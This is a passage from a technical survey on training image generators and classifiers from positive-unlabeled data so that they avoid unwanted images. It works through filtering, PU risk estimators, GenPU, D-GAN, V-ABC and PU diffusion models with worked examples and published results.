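Takahashi and colleagues point out that several methods for erasing a concept from a trained image generator rely on clean data too. Heng and Soh's method, for example, retrains the model so that the condition that used to produce unwanted images produces something else, such as random noise. This requires a conditional model and assumes the rest of the training data is already free of unwanted images.

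### Filtering and rejection

A trainer without clean labels can leave the generator alone and check what comes out of it. Write $r(x)$ for the unwanted posterior. If the generator samples from $p_U$ and we accept each sample with probability $1-r(x)$, the accepted samples have density proportional to

$$p_U(x)\,(1-r(x))=p_U(x)-\beta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)=(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{wanted}}(x)$$

The right-hand side sums to $1-\beta$, which is therefore the share of samples we accept. Dividing by it gives $p_{\text{wanted}}$ exactly. For 1,000 samples in the example:

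| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 400 | 320 | 180 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of acceptance | 1 | 1 | 4/9 | 0 | |
| Accepted | 400 | 320 | 80 | 0 | 800 |

On average, one accepted sample takes $1/(1-\beta)$ attempts, which is 1.25 at $\beta=0.2$ and 1.1 for the digit 8 in MNIST. Rejection therefore adds little computation unless most of the output is unwanted. Users can raise the rate by asking for unwanted material, but the worst generator in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment produced unsafe images for only 26.4% of prompts, even though most of the prompts were written to provoke such images. Discarding all the unsafe images would take about 1.4 attempts per accepted image.

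The more serious problem is that the generator can still produce everything it could before, and anyone with a copy of the model can skip the check. The check also has to work on generated images, which may have flaws that were absent from the classifier's training data.

Filtering applies the same rule to the unlabeled data before training. The trainer either discards items at random or, less wastefully, multiplies each item's training loss by $1-r(x)$, much as Butter, Huetsch and colleagues weight particle collisions. Either way, the classifier runs once per training item and adds no time to sampling. A copied model is safe to the extent that the filter worked. But the filter's mistakes affect what the generator learns, and if the user later objects to another kind of picture, the trainer has to retrain the generator from scratch. With rejection, one can replace the classifier or raise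 the avoidance strength at any time.

Both methods depend on the accuracy of $r$. If a classifier estimates the posterior at D as 0.95 instead of 1, then 5 of the 100 torture scenes are accepted, and D makes up 0.6% of the accepted samples. More importantly, nobody has labeled any wanted data, so an ordinary classifier that separates wanted from unwanted items has no wanted examples to train on.

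### Finding the unwanted posterior

It is possible to train a classifier on the labels that do exist and correct its output. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assumed that every item of the labeled class has the same chance $c$ of receiving a label, whatever it looks like. In our terms, an item gets a mark only if it is unwanted and somebody then happens to mark it, so

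$$P(\text{marked}\mid x)=c\cdot P(\text{unwanted}\mid x)$$

The trainer can teach an ordinary classifier to predict which items have marks, then divide its output by $c$. In the MNIST example, 586 of 5,851 8s have marks, so $c\approx0.1$. For a clear 8, the ideal classifier outputs 0.1, because nine in ten such images have no mark. Dividing by $c$ gives a posterior probability of 1 that the image is unwanted. If the output for an ambiguous digit is 0.05, that probability is 0.5.

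This is the posterior for an image from the whole dataset. Once the trainer has set the marked images aside, an image that remains is slightly less likely to be an 8. Elkan and Noto give the corrected weight, where $g(x)$ is the classifier's output:

$$P(\text{unwanted}\mid x,\text{unmarked})=\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

For the ambiguous digit, this weight is 0.47. Elkan and Noto use these weights to train a second classifier, counting each unlabeled item partly as one class and partly as the other. The same weights would also work for a filtered generator.

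Outside a benchmark, $c$ is unknown. Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the classifier's output over marked examples that it did not train on. In a test with two clouds of points and a true $c$ of 0.2, 20 such examples gave 0.193. This estimate works only if marked examples are unmistakably unwanted, which wound pictures are not. If a moderator marks one in ten of the gore site's pictures, the ideal classifier outputs 0.1 for D and 0.056 for C. Marked pictures are half C and half D, so the average is 0.078. Dividing by this gives D a posterior of 1.29, which is impossible, and C one of 0.71 instead of 0.56. The implied contamination rate is 0.257, the same overestimate that the unpenalized Pearson fit produces. Elkan and Noto also consider using the largest output instead of the average. Here that would be 0.1, which is correct because D is never wanted, but a maximum is noisier than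 an average.

Counting the marked examples gives only the product $\beta c$, here 0.02, which fits $\beta=0.1$ with $c=0.2$ as well as $\beta=0.2$ with $c=0.1$. Choosing between them depends on the assumption that marked examples are unmistakably unwanted. Elkan and Noto therefore overstate what the marks contribute when they stress that the contamination rate can be estimated if the marked examples come from the collection itself, but not if they were gathered separately.

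### Which examples get marked

All of this requires the marked examples to be a random draw from the unwanted data, an assumption called "selected completely at random". *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, notes that most PU methods make this assumption, largely because it reduces the problem to ordinary classification. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) argues that it fails in most real problems. The paper contrasts it with a weaker assumption, "selected at random", under which an item's chance of being labeled may depend only on its features.

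The weaker assumption fits a moderator who notices torture scenes more readily than wounds. Suppose the moderator marks 10% of the gore site's Ds and 2% of its Cs. Five in six marked pictures are then Ds, although the gore site carries both equally often. If the trainer knows both marking rates, they can restore the proportions by counting each marked D 10 times and each marked C 50 times. Usually nobody knows these rates, and weighting can't correct for a kind of picture that the moderator never marks.

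*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposes a test of whether the marks are random. The test compares the real labels with artificial ones generated to satisfy the assumption, which show how a test statistic behaves when the assumption holds. The paper recommends the test as a first step in choosing a PU method. But no such test can work from the marks alone. If a moderator marks only Ds, the marks look just like a random draw from an unwanted class that contains only Ds. Telling the two cases apart requires some further assumption about which unmarked items are unwanted, and for the wound picture that is the point in dispute.

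### The positive-unlabeled risk

Much of PU learning trains the classifier directly, without estimating $c$. Let $\ell_{\text{unwanted}}(x)$ be the classifier's loss on $x$ if $x$ is unwanted, and $\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)$ its loss if $x$ is wanted. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average loss over both classes in their true proportions:

$$R=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\ell_{\text{unwanted}}(x)]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wanted}}[\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)]$$

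The trainer has no wanted examples with which to estimate the last term. But $(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{wanted}}=p_U-\beta\,p_{\text{unwanted}}$, and averages subtract in the same way as densities, so

$$R=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\ell_{\text{unwanted}}(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{U}[\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)]$$

The first term penalizes the classifier for missing marked examples. The second penalizes it for every item it flags in the collection, as if the whole collection were wanted. Some of those items are unwanted, so this penalty is too large, and the third term subtracts the excess.

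A classifier that flags C and D misses no marked examples, so the first term is 0. It flags 28% of the collection, and subtracting the refund of 0.2 gives a risk of 0.08. This is correct because its only mistakes are the wound pictures from ordinary sites, which are 8% of the collection. A classifier that flags only D misses the gore site's wound pictures, so its risk is $0.1+0.1-0.1=0.1$.

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived a version of this for losses that satisfy $\ell_{\text{unwanted}}(x)+\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)=1$. The first and third terms then combine, leaving

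$$R=2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\ell_{\text{unwanted}}(x)]+\mathbb{E}_U[\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)]-\beta$$

Standard software can minimize this objective because it is an ordinary classification problem between labeled and unlabeled items, with different weights for the two kinds of error. If the two losses do not add up to a constant, an extra penalty remains. In a test that separated handwritten 0s from 7s, with 90% of the unlabeled data in the labeled class, a classifier trained with the popular hinge loss put every image in that class and had a 9.9% error rate. With the ramp loss, where the two losses do add up to a constant, the error rate was 1.8%. The difference was much smaller when the labeled class made up 20% of the unlabeled data, which is closer to the usual share of unwanted images.

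The ramp loss is not convex, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. A year later, *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) removed the need for it by using different losses for labeled and unlabeled examples. With a suitable pair of losses, the correction cancels the bias and the whole problem is convex for simple models. The resulting classifiers were as accurate as the earlier ones and took much less computation.

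It may seem that real labels for wanted data must be better than this roundabout estimate, but they need not be. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compared the error bounds. In our notation, with $n$ for the number of examples of each kind, the bound for PU learning is tighter when

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_{\text{unwanted}}}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}<\frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{n_{\text{wanted}}}}$$

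With $\beta=0.2$, 1,000 marked examples and 60,000 unlabeled ones, ordinary classification would need about 5,900 labeled wanted examples to have the better bound. This assumes that $\beta$ is known and that the classifier is not too flexible.

A wrong estimate of $\beta$ can badly harm the classifier. Du Plessis and colleagues show that if the trainer uses an estimate $\hat\beta$, the classifier behaves as if missed unwanted items had weight $2\hat\beta-\beta$ instead of $\beta$. At $\hat\beta=0.1$, half the true value, this weight is zero, so flagging even D does not reduce the classifier's loss. They also find that a rough estimate is good enough when the labeled class dominates the collection, but that an accurate one is necessary when that class is rare, as unwanted data usually is.

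### When the estimated risk falls below zero

The second and third terms of the risk sum to the nonnegative quantity $(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wanted}}[\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)]$, but their estimate from a finite sample can easily become negative when a large neural network memorizes the marked examples.

Suppose such a network memorizes the 586 marked 8s and gives each a 99.9999% probability of being unwanted, while giving every other image 1%. With the usual logarithmic loss, the first term is almost zero and the second is 0.01. The subtracted term is $0.089\times13.8\approx1.23$, because the loss for labeling a marked image "wanted" would be 13.8. The estimated risk is therefore about −1.22, even though the network fails to recognize any new 8 and its true risk is about 0.42. It can lower the estimate without limit by becoming more certain about the same 586 images.

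Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated the problem on even and odd digits. They had 100 labeled even digits, 59,900 unlabeled images and a small network that still had hundreds of times more parameters than there were labels. The estimated risk on the training data kept falling and became negative, while the risk on test data stopped improving and ended above that of a classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits. Their remedy is to put a floor under the part that cannot be negative:

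$$\tilde R=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\ell_{\text{unwanted}}(x)]+\max\Big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{U}[\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\ell_{\text{wanted}}(x)]\Big\}$$

Here the averages are over the samples. Training runs on small batches, and when the difference in a batch falls below zero, the algorithm takes a step that raises it again, which undoes some of the memorization. With this change, the same network finished with the lowest test risk of the three.

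The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average. Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow, if the classifier's risk on wanted data stays above some positive amount. They also tested rates from 80% to 120% of the true one. Setting the rate too low generally did more harm than setting it too high, and on one set of color photographs the highest setting gave the best results. They attribute this to the floor applying more often when the rate is larger.

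The non-negative method can fail when batches are small. *Generating Relevant Counter-Examples from a Positive Unlabeled Dataset for Image Classification* tested it on even and odd digits. Its accuracy was 93.2% with batches of 512 images but 50.7%, no better than guessing, with batches of 64. The paper attributes the drop to the share of even digits, which varies from batch to batch. The scarcity of labels may also contribute, since there were 1,000 labeled images to 60,000 unlabeled ones, and a mixed batch of 64 would contain about one labeled image.

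Positive-unlabeled learning methods still usually start from the non-negative risk. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on it to handle unequal class sizes and labeled-class items that are hard to tell from the rest. Takahashi and colleagues apply it to generation by replacing the classifier's loss with one based on a diffusion model.

### A boundary or a whole distribution

Negative-unlabeled (NU) and PU learning start from the same kind of data, with the class names swapped. Both depend on the contamination rate, and both give biased results if the labeled examples are unrepresentative. Niu and colleagues analyzed "NU learning" for classifiers before the name was used for generators.

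They differ in what the trained model has to do. A classifier needs only a boundary, but a generator has to produce each kind of picture at the right rate. In the example, the lowest-risk classifier flags C, the wound picture, because its unwanted posterior of 0.556 is just above one half. Using this classifier as a filter removes C entirely, which is deletion, whereas a generator that aims at subtraction should produce C 10% of the time. Filtering for subtraction therefore requires the probability behind the classifier's decision, and that probability has to be accurate. If the posterior at D were estimated as 0.6 instead of 1, the classifier would still correctly flag every D, but rejecting with that probability would let 40% of them through.

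A generator must also learn how common each wanted item is. The unwanted posterior is zero for both A and B, so a classifier that estimates this posterior cannot be used to tell that A is more common than B. The generator has to learn that by modeling the unlabeled data.

The two tasks also put the labeled class to opposite uses. In most PU applications, the labeled class is the one people want to find. Elkan and Noto, for instance, had a database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes and wanted to find others that belonged in it. A generator for that class would have been straightforward to set up, because the database supplied clean training examples. In negative-unlabeled learning, the labeled class is the one to avoid, and the generator has to reproduce the other class, which has no clean examples and is more varied. Du Plessis and colleagues mention satellite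 images in which urban areas are easy to label but rural land is too diverse to label easily. A classifier can treat all rural land as "not urban", but a generator would have to draw the fields, forests and lakes.

### Generators that serve a classifier

Some PU methods train generators, but only as a step towards a classifier. *Generative Adversarial Positive-Unlabelled Learning* (Hou, Chaib-draa and colleagues, 2017) introduced GenPU, which learns to generate both classes and then trains an ordinary classifier on the generated examples. A user who wants only a generator could keep the one for wanted data and discard the rest.

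GenPU has two generators, whose distributions we can call $q_{\text{unwanted}}$ and $q_{\text{wanted}}$, and three discriminators. One discriminator compares marked examples with the output of the unwanted generator, which tries to match them. Another compares the unlabeled data with the output of both generators, mixed in the proportions $\beta$ and $1-\beta$. The last compares marked examples with the output of the wanted generator, which in this case tries to look as different as possible. If all the discriminators are ideal, the generators minimize

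$$\beta w_1\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{unwanted}}\,\|\,q_{\text{unwanted}})+w_2\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_U\,\|\,\beta q_{\text{unwanted}}+(1-\beta)q_{\text{wanted}}\big)-(1-\beta)w_3\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{unwanted}}\,\|\,q_{\text{wanted}})$$

apart from constants. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and largest for distributions that do not overlap, and the $w$'s are weights that the trainer chooses. Hou and colleagues prove that the optimum recovers both classes exactly if $\beta$ is known and the classes are well separated.

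Only the last term requires the classes to be separate. When the other two divergences are zero, $q_{\text{unwanted}}$ equals $p_{\text{unwanted}}$ and the mixture equals $p_U$, so by the same subtraction as before, $q_{\text{wanted}}$ must equal $p_{\text{wanted}}$, even if the classes overlap. The last term rewards the wanted generator for staying away from marked examples, so when the classes overlap, it pushes the generator to produce fewer wound pictures than it should. The term may still make training easier when the classes are separate.

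Hou and colleagues mixed 5,000 images of one digit with 5,000 of another and labeled between 1 and 100 images of one of them. For 3s and 5s with 100 labels, the final classifier was 98.3% accurate, compared with 96.9% for the non-negative risk method. With a single label it still reached 97.6%, while the non-negative risk method fell to 56.3%. One label was enough because the data consisted of two digits in known, equal proportions, so the generators could largely find the two groups without labels and needed the label only to identify which was which. Removing one digit from ten, or one kind of image from a varied collection, is harder. Classifier accuracy is also a poor measure of coverage, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that GenPU may suffer from mode collapse when the data has many varieties.

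D-GAN, the method proposed in *Generating Relevant Counter-Examples*, is much simpler. It has one generator and one discriminator, and it doesn't need $\beta$. The only change to an ordinary adversarial network is that the discriminator learns to reject marked examples along with generated ones. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{U}[-\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[-\log(1-D(G(z)))]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[-\log(1-D(x))]$$

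The first term counts unmarked 8s as real, but the last term counts marked 8s as fake. If we ignore the generator, the best discriminator gives an item that is always unwanted a score of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is below one half for any $\beta$, and an item that is never unwanted a score of 1. The generator is trained to produce high-scoring items, so it moves towards wanted data.

The paper argues from this, without proof, that the generator converges to the distribution of the wanted data, but this isn't true when the classes overlap. With the generator's distribution $q$ included, the best discriminator is $D(x)=p_U(x)/(p_U(x)+p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)+q(x))$. The generator shifts towards whatever scores highest, so it can settle only when everything it produces has the same score and nothing else scores higher. In the example, this happens when it produces A and B with probabilities 0.556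 and 0.444. Both then score 0.42, while C scores 0.26 and D scores 0.17. The generator no longer produces C or D, so the wound picture is deleted.

In general, the generator settles at $q(x)=\max\{0,\;t\,p_U(x)-p_{\text{unwanted}}(x)\}$, where $t$ makes the probabilities sum to one and is at most 2. D-GAN therefore subtracts as though the contamination rate were $1/t$, which is at least one half. It can do without $\beta$ because it subtracts far more than most collections require. A trainer who knows $\beta$ can multiply the last term of the loss by $\beta/(1-\beta)$, here 0.25, and the same calculation then gives $p_{\text{wanted}}$ exactly.

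In one of the paper's experiments, the unlabeled points were spread evenly over a square, and the labeled points formed a half circle inside it. The generator avoided the half circle and a narrow margin around it. The paper counts the margin as a strength because it shows that the generator does not follow the edge of the labeled data too closely. This is reasonable if the generated points serve as counter-examples for a classifier, since points near the boundary are of doubtful use for that purpose, but a user who wants the generator to cover all the wanted data loses the part that falls in the margin.

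D-GAN's results on images depended heavily on the discriminator's normalization and dropout. Batch normalization rescales a network's activity using the average and spread of the current batch. Because D-GAN feeds labeled and unlabeled images to the discriminator in separate batches, the network rescales them differently and fails to connect labeled faces with similar unlabeled ones. When male faces were the labeled class and made up half of the unlabeled celebrity photographs, the generator still produced about 50% men with batch normalization. Judging by eye, it produced only women with spectral normalization, which rescales the network's weights independently of the batch, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout helps because the discriminator, like a PU classifier, can otherwise memorize the labeled examples and accept unlabeled examples of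 the same kind as real.

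## Bounded penalties: training autoencoders and diffusion models against unwanted examples

An adversarial network has a discriminator, which can learn to reject marked examples. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models have none. They train by lowering a loss $\ell(x)$ on each training item, which makes them more likely to generate items like it. The obvious way to use marked examples is to raise the loss on them while lowering it on everything else, which means minimizing

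$$\mathbb{E}_U[\ell(x)]-w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\ell(x)]$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much the marked examples count. Because the unlabeled data is a mixture, this equals

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{wanted}}[\ell(x)]+(\beta-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}[\ell(x)]$$

If $w$ is smaller than the contamination rate $\beta$, training still teaches the model to generate unwanted data, because the unmarked 8s in the collection outweigh the marked ones. If $w$ is larger than $\beta$, training pushes the loss on 8s as high as possible. Squared error and negative log-probability have no upper limit, so the loss on 8s keeps growing and training diverges.

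When $w=\beta$, the unwanted term disappears and the model learns from the wanted data alone, but this holds only for exact averages. In a finite sample, the estimated number of wanted torture scenes (picture D in the earlier example) is negative about half the time, and then the objective again rewards an ever larger loss on D.

If the generator were a table of four probabilities, this would do little harm, because the probability of D would fall to zero and the other three would keep their proportions. But a neural network uses the same weights for all its outputs, so a step that makes its 8s worse also changes its 3s. The reward for making an 8 worse stays the same size however bad the 8 already is, and it eventually outweighs the rest of the training.

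The collapse can be quick. *UNO* (2025) tried to make a generator of handwritten digits forget the digit 1. After 49 steps of raising the loss on 1s, the model had lost much more than that digit, and ordinary training on the other digits alongside these steps did not prevent the damage. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), a language model trained this way degenerated into noise, and its loss on text it was meant to retain exploded within tens of steps. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that a network's weights and gradients can diverge when training maximizes the usual classification loss. It also reports that weights grew excessively when this maximization was combined with ordinary training on other data.

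### Reading the loss as a probability

A fix came from anomaly detection, which aims to recognize unusual items rather than generate usual ones. *Autoencoding Binary Classifiers for Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yamanaka, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) uses plain autoencoders, which compress an item to a short code and rebuild it but have no prior from which to sample new codes. The loss is the reconstruction error, and an item that the autoencoder rebuilds badly counts as an anomaly. An earlier detector subtracted the error on known anomalies from the objective and gradually lost the ability to rebuild normal items.

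Yamanaka and colleagues turned the loss into a classifier. They defined the probability that an item is normal, or in our terms wanted, as

$$P_\theta(\text{wanted}\mid x)=e^{-\ell(x)}$$

This is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the error grows. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label. For a wanted item that is $-\log e^{-\ell(x)}=\ell(x)$, so training on wanted items doesn't change at all. For an unwanted item it is

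$$-\log\big(1-e^{-\ell(x)}\big)$$

This penalty is very large when the model rebuilds an unwanted item well, and it falls towards zero as the reconstruction gets worse. Its slope with respect to the loss is $-1/(e^{\ell}-1)$. The size of the slope is the strength with which training pushes the loss upwards:

| Loss $\ell$ | $P_\theta(\text{wanted}\mid x)$ | Penalty | Upward push, $1/(e^{\ell}-1)$ |
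|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 2.35 | 9.51 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.459 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Subtracting the loss gives a push of 1 in every row. The new penalty gives a stronger push while the model's probability that the item is wanted is above one half, and a weaker push once it falls below. At a loss of 10 the push is almost zero, so the network can fit the wanted data.

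Yamanaka and colleagues' objective is bounded below, which is all that minimizing it requires. They also describe it as bounded above, but the penalty grows without limit as the loss approaches zero. In one test, cars were normal and trucks were known anomalies. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal item, so guessing gives 0.5. Their method reached 0.847 (standard deviation 0.008 over five runs), while the detector that subtracts the error reached 0.658 (standard deviation 0.123).

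Another bounded loss is $1/\ell$ on unwanted items, but the trainer has to decide how much weight to give it. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) compared several losses for making a trained image generator forget a concept. With squared error, the generated images suddenly degenerated partway through 500 training steps but recovered by the end. A loss with bounded gradients avoided this and better preserved what the model was supposed to keep.

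The classifier's weakness is that $e^{-\ell}$ depends on the units of the loss. Suppose one program sums the squared errors of 784 pixels and another averages them. The same reconstruction might have a loss of 10 in the first program and 0.013 in the second. The first would classify the item as certainly unwanted and stop pushing, while the second would classify it as almost certainly wanted and push with a strength of about 78.

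### V-ABC: a variational autoencoder with a penalty

Bergamin and colleagues built their generator by adding this penalty to a variational autoencoder. They called the result V-ABC, for Variational Auto-encoding Binary Classifier. With the label $y=1$ for an unlabeled item and $y=0$ for a marked one, the loss for an item $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)+y\,L(x)-(1-y)\log\big(1-e^{-\gamma L(x)}\big),\qquad L(x)=\frac{\|x-\tilde x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

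where $\tilde x$ is the reconstruction and $\sigma^2$ is a fixed variance, 2.5 on MNIST. The divergence term, which keeps codes close to the prior, applies to all items. Unlabeled items also contribute their reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder, and marked items contribute the penalty instead.

The new parameter $\gamma$ rescales the loss inside the penalty, so the upward push on the loss becomes $\gamma/(e^{\gamma L}-1)$. At a loss of 10, the push is 0.000045 with $\gamma=1$ but 0.077 with $\gamma=0.05$. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the push fade more slowly as the loss grows, so it still affects items that the model already rebuilds badly. As $\gamma$ approaches infinity, the penalty vanishes.

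Bergamin and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ during training. They suggest starting at about 4, so that the model first learns to rebuild digits without much interference, and then decreasing $\gamma$ gradually along an S-shaped curve. On MNIST the decrease took five passes through the data and ended at 0.05. Marked images were rare, so they filled each batch of 80 with equal numbers of marked and unlabeled images, which made a marked 8 count far more on average than an unmarked one.

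The MNIST experiment used 1, 7 and 8 in turn as the unwanted digit, with three random seeds for each. With about a fifth of the unwanted digit's images marked, the average unwanted rate was 0.14%, compared with 8.31% for an ordinary variational autoencoder. The 8.31% is close to the contamination rate of these collections, which is 8.0% to 9.2% depending on the digit.

Given an 8 to rebuild, the ordinary autoencoder returns an 8, but V-ABC returns another digit, such as a plausible 3 or 9. For most digits, V-ABC's encoder outputs a narrow range of codes that belong to that digit. For an 8, it outputs a range almost as wide as the prior, so the decoder receives a nearly random code and draws some other digit. Bergamin and colleagues explain that V-ABC works as long as the wanted digits fill the whole space of codes and leave no room for 8s.

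With fewer marked images, the unwanted rate was much higher and varied more between runs. The experiments marked 10%, 20% and 30% of the unwanted digit's images, so even the smallest set had about 600. Marking that many is easy for digits, but it is more than the "small set of examples" that a user might want to supply. Lowering $\gamma$ reduced the average unwanted rate further but made occasional runs go badly wrong.

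Bergamin and colleagues did not report FID or coverage on MNIST. Their experiments on the two half-moons, with the upper one unwanted, suggest some loss of coverage. V-ABC avoided the end of the lower moon closest to the upper one, and a larger share of its samples than of the data lay at a safer distance. A very small $\gamma$ distorted the shape of the lower moon. Bergamin and colleagues welcome the shift away from the upper moon, but a user who wants to match the distribution of the wanted data would consider it an error.

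### Positive-unlabeled diffusion

V-ABC treats the whole unlabeled collection as wanted, although it contains thousands of unmarked 8s. Takahashi and colleagues used the same penalty on diffusion models and corrected for the contamination with the positive-unlabeled risk described above. Their loss $\ell(x)$ is the usual diffusion loss. Reading $e^{-\ell(x)}$ as the probability that $x$ is wanted gives the two classification losses that the risk requires, $\ell$ for wanted items and $-\log(1-e^{-\ell})$ for unwanted ones. With the floor from Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative version, the objective is

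$$\beta P_M+\max\big\{0,\;L_U-\beta L_M\big\}$$

Here $L_U$ and $L_M$ are the average diffusion losses on the unlabeled and the marked items, and $P_M$ is the average penalty on the marked items.

Each training step takes a batch of marked and unlabeled items, adds noise to them and computes these three averages. If $L_U$ is at least $\beta L_M$, the algorithm adjusts the network to lower the whole expression. Otherwise, it leaves out the penalty and takes a step that raises $L_U-\beta L_M$. With $\beta=0.1$, this happens when the average loss on marked items is more than ten times the average loss on unlabeled ones. The floor therefore limits how large the loss on marked items can become, which the penalty alone does not do.

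Unwanted images in the unlabeled data pull the loss on such images down with strength $\beta$, and the term $-\beta L_M$ pushes it up with the same strength, so the two cancel. With the correction, the only remaining force on an unwanted image's loss is the penalty's upward push of $\beta/(e^{\ell}-1)$.

Takahashi and colleagues also justify the penalty theoretically, as an upper bound on $-\ell(x)$, which they would like to minimize on unwanted data. The bound is true but gives little reason to choose this penalty, because $-\ell(x)$ is never positive and so any nonnegative function is an upper bound on it. The better reasons for the penalty are that it falls as the loss rises and that it cannot go below zero.

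The experiments used four image collections, each divided into a wanted and an unwanted class. The classes were even and odd digits in MNIST, animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 and STL10 (two collections of small photographs), and male and female celebrities in CelebA. Each unlabeled set held one unwanted image for every ten wanted ones, and the marked set was as large as the unwanted part of the unlabeled set. The experiments compared an ordinary diffusion model, one trained with the penalty but with all unlabeled data treated as wanted, and one trained with both the penalty and the PU correction. The table gives non-sensitive rates, so higher is better.

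| Wanted class | Rate: ordinary | Rate: penalty only | Rate: PU diffusion | FID: ordinary | FID: PU diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained from scratch* | | | | | |
| MNIST, even | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.978 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, odd | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.975 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.842 | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, animals | 0.917 | 0.918 | 0.967 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| STL10, vehicles | 0.824 | 0.822 | 0.944 | 122.8 | 120.6 |
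| STL10, animals | 0.858 | 0.863 | 0.947 | 136.0 | 149.8 |
| *Fine-tuned* | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles | 0.741 | 0.763 | 0.858 | 26.7 | 19.0 |
| CIFAR-10, animals | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.954 | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| CelebA, male | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.973 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| CelebA, female | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.942 | 30.5 | 39.1 |

The PU correction reduced the unwanted rate in all ten comparisons. On even digits it fell from 9.6% to 2.2%, and on male faces from 13.4% to 2.7%. The results on CIFAR-10 vehicles were weaker. The classifier labeled 23.8% of the images from the ordinary model trained from scratch as animals, although animals made up only 9.1% of that model's training data. With PU diffusion, the rate was still 15.8%. Some of these images may be malformed vehicles rather than animals, since the FID of about 34 indicates fairly poor images.

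Takahashi and colleagues conclude that their method prevents unwanted output "without compromising image quality", and they call the deterioration in FID extremely small. The table only partly supports this. FID fell or stayed about the same for vehicles and for the fine-tuned animals, but it rose by 28% for female faces, by 41% for even digits and by 69% for odd ones. They computed FID against test images from the wanted class only, so removing unwanted images should have lowered it. Where it rose, the model must have lost quality or variety, and FID doesn't distinguish between the two. On MNIST, at least, both FID values are low and the damage may be hard to see.

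Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model. Here the model could already generate both classes, and fine-tuning ran for 20 passes through the new data. With the same random seed, the ordinary and PU models generated mostly similar images, except that the PU model generated men in place of the ordinary model's women. This suggests that the correction changes fairly little besides the unwanted images. The method still requires retraining for every new kind of unwanted data. Takagi and Sugiyama avoid this by leaving the diffusion model unchanged and training a PU classifier during generation.

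### Setting β higher than the true rate

For these experiments, Takahashi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, close to the true rate of 0.091. They also tried other values on CIFAR-10. With vehicles as the wanted class, the unwanted rate and FID were both best when $\beta$ was between 0.15 and 0.2, about twice the true rate. With animals, the unwanted rate was best at 0.2, but FID was best at or below the true rate.

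An inflated $\beta$ subtracts more unwanted data than the collection contains. On an item like D, which is never wanted, the pull and the push no longer cancel, leaving an extra upward push that doesn't fade as the loss grows. This is the divergent objective from the beginning of the section, except that the floor now stops it from diverging. The extra push would plausibly help against unwanted images and harm wanted images that resemble them.

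The same pattern appears in *Deep Positive-Unlabeled Anomaly Detection for Contaminated Unlabeled Data* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an earlier detector built on the PU correction. Their unlabeled data held 250 anomalies among 4,750 items, a contamination rate of 5.3%. They set the detector's contamination rate to 10%, the share of anomalies in the whole training set including the labeled ones, and on most datasets detection was best at around that value. A user who cares mainly about avoidance should therefore probably set the rate too high rather than too low, as long as somebody also checks the wanted output.

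### One person in Stable Diffusion

Takahashi and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, to draw middle-aged men but not the actor Brad Pitt. The unlabeled set contained 64 pictures of middle-aged men and 16 of Pitt, and the marked set contained another 20 of Pitt. Stable Diffusion itself had generated all of these pictures. After ordinary fine-tuning, a classifier judged that 80% of the fine-tuned model's pictures of middle-aged men did not show Pitt, the same share as in the training data. The share was 84% with the penalty alone and 99% with the PU correction.

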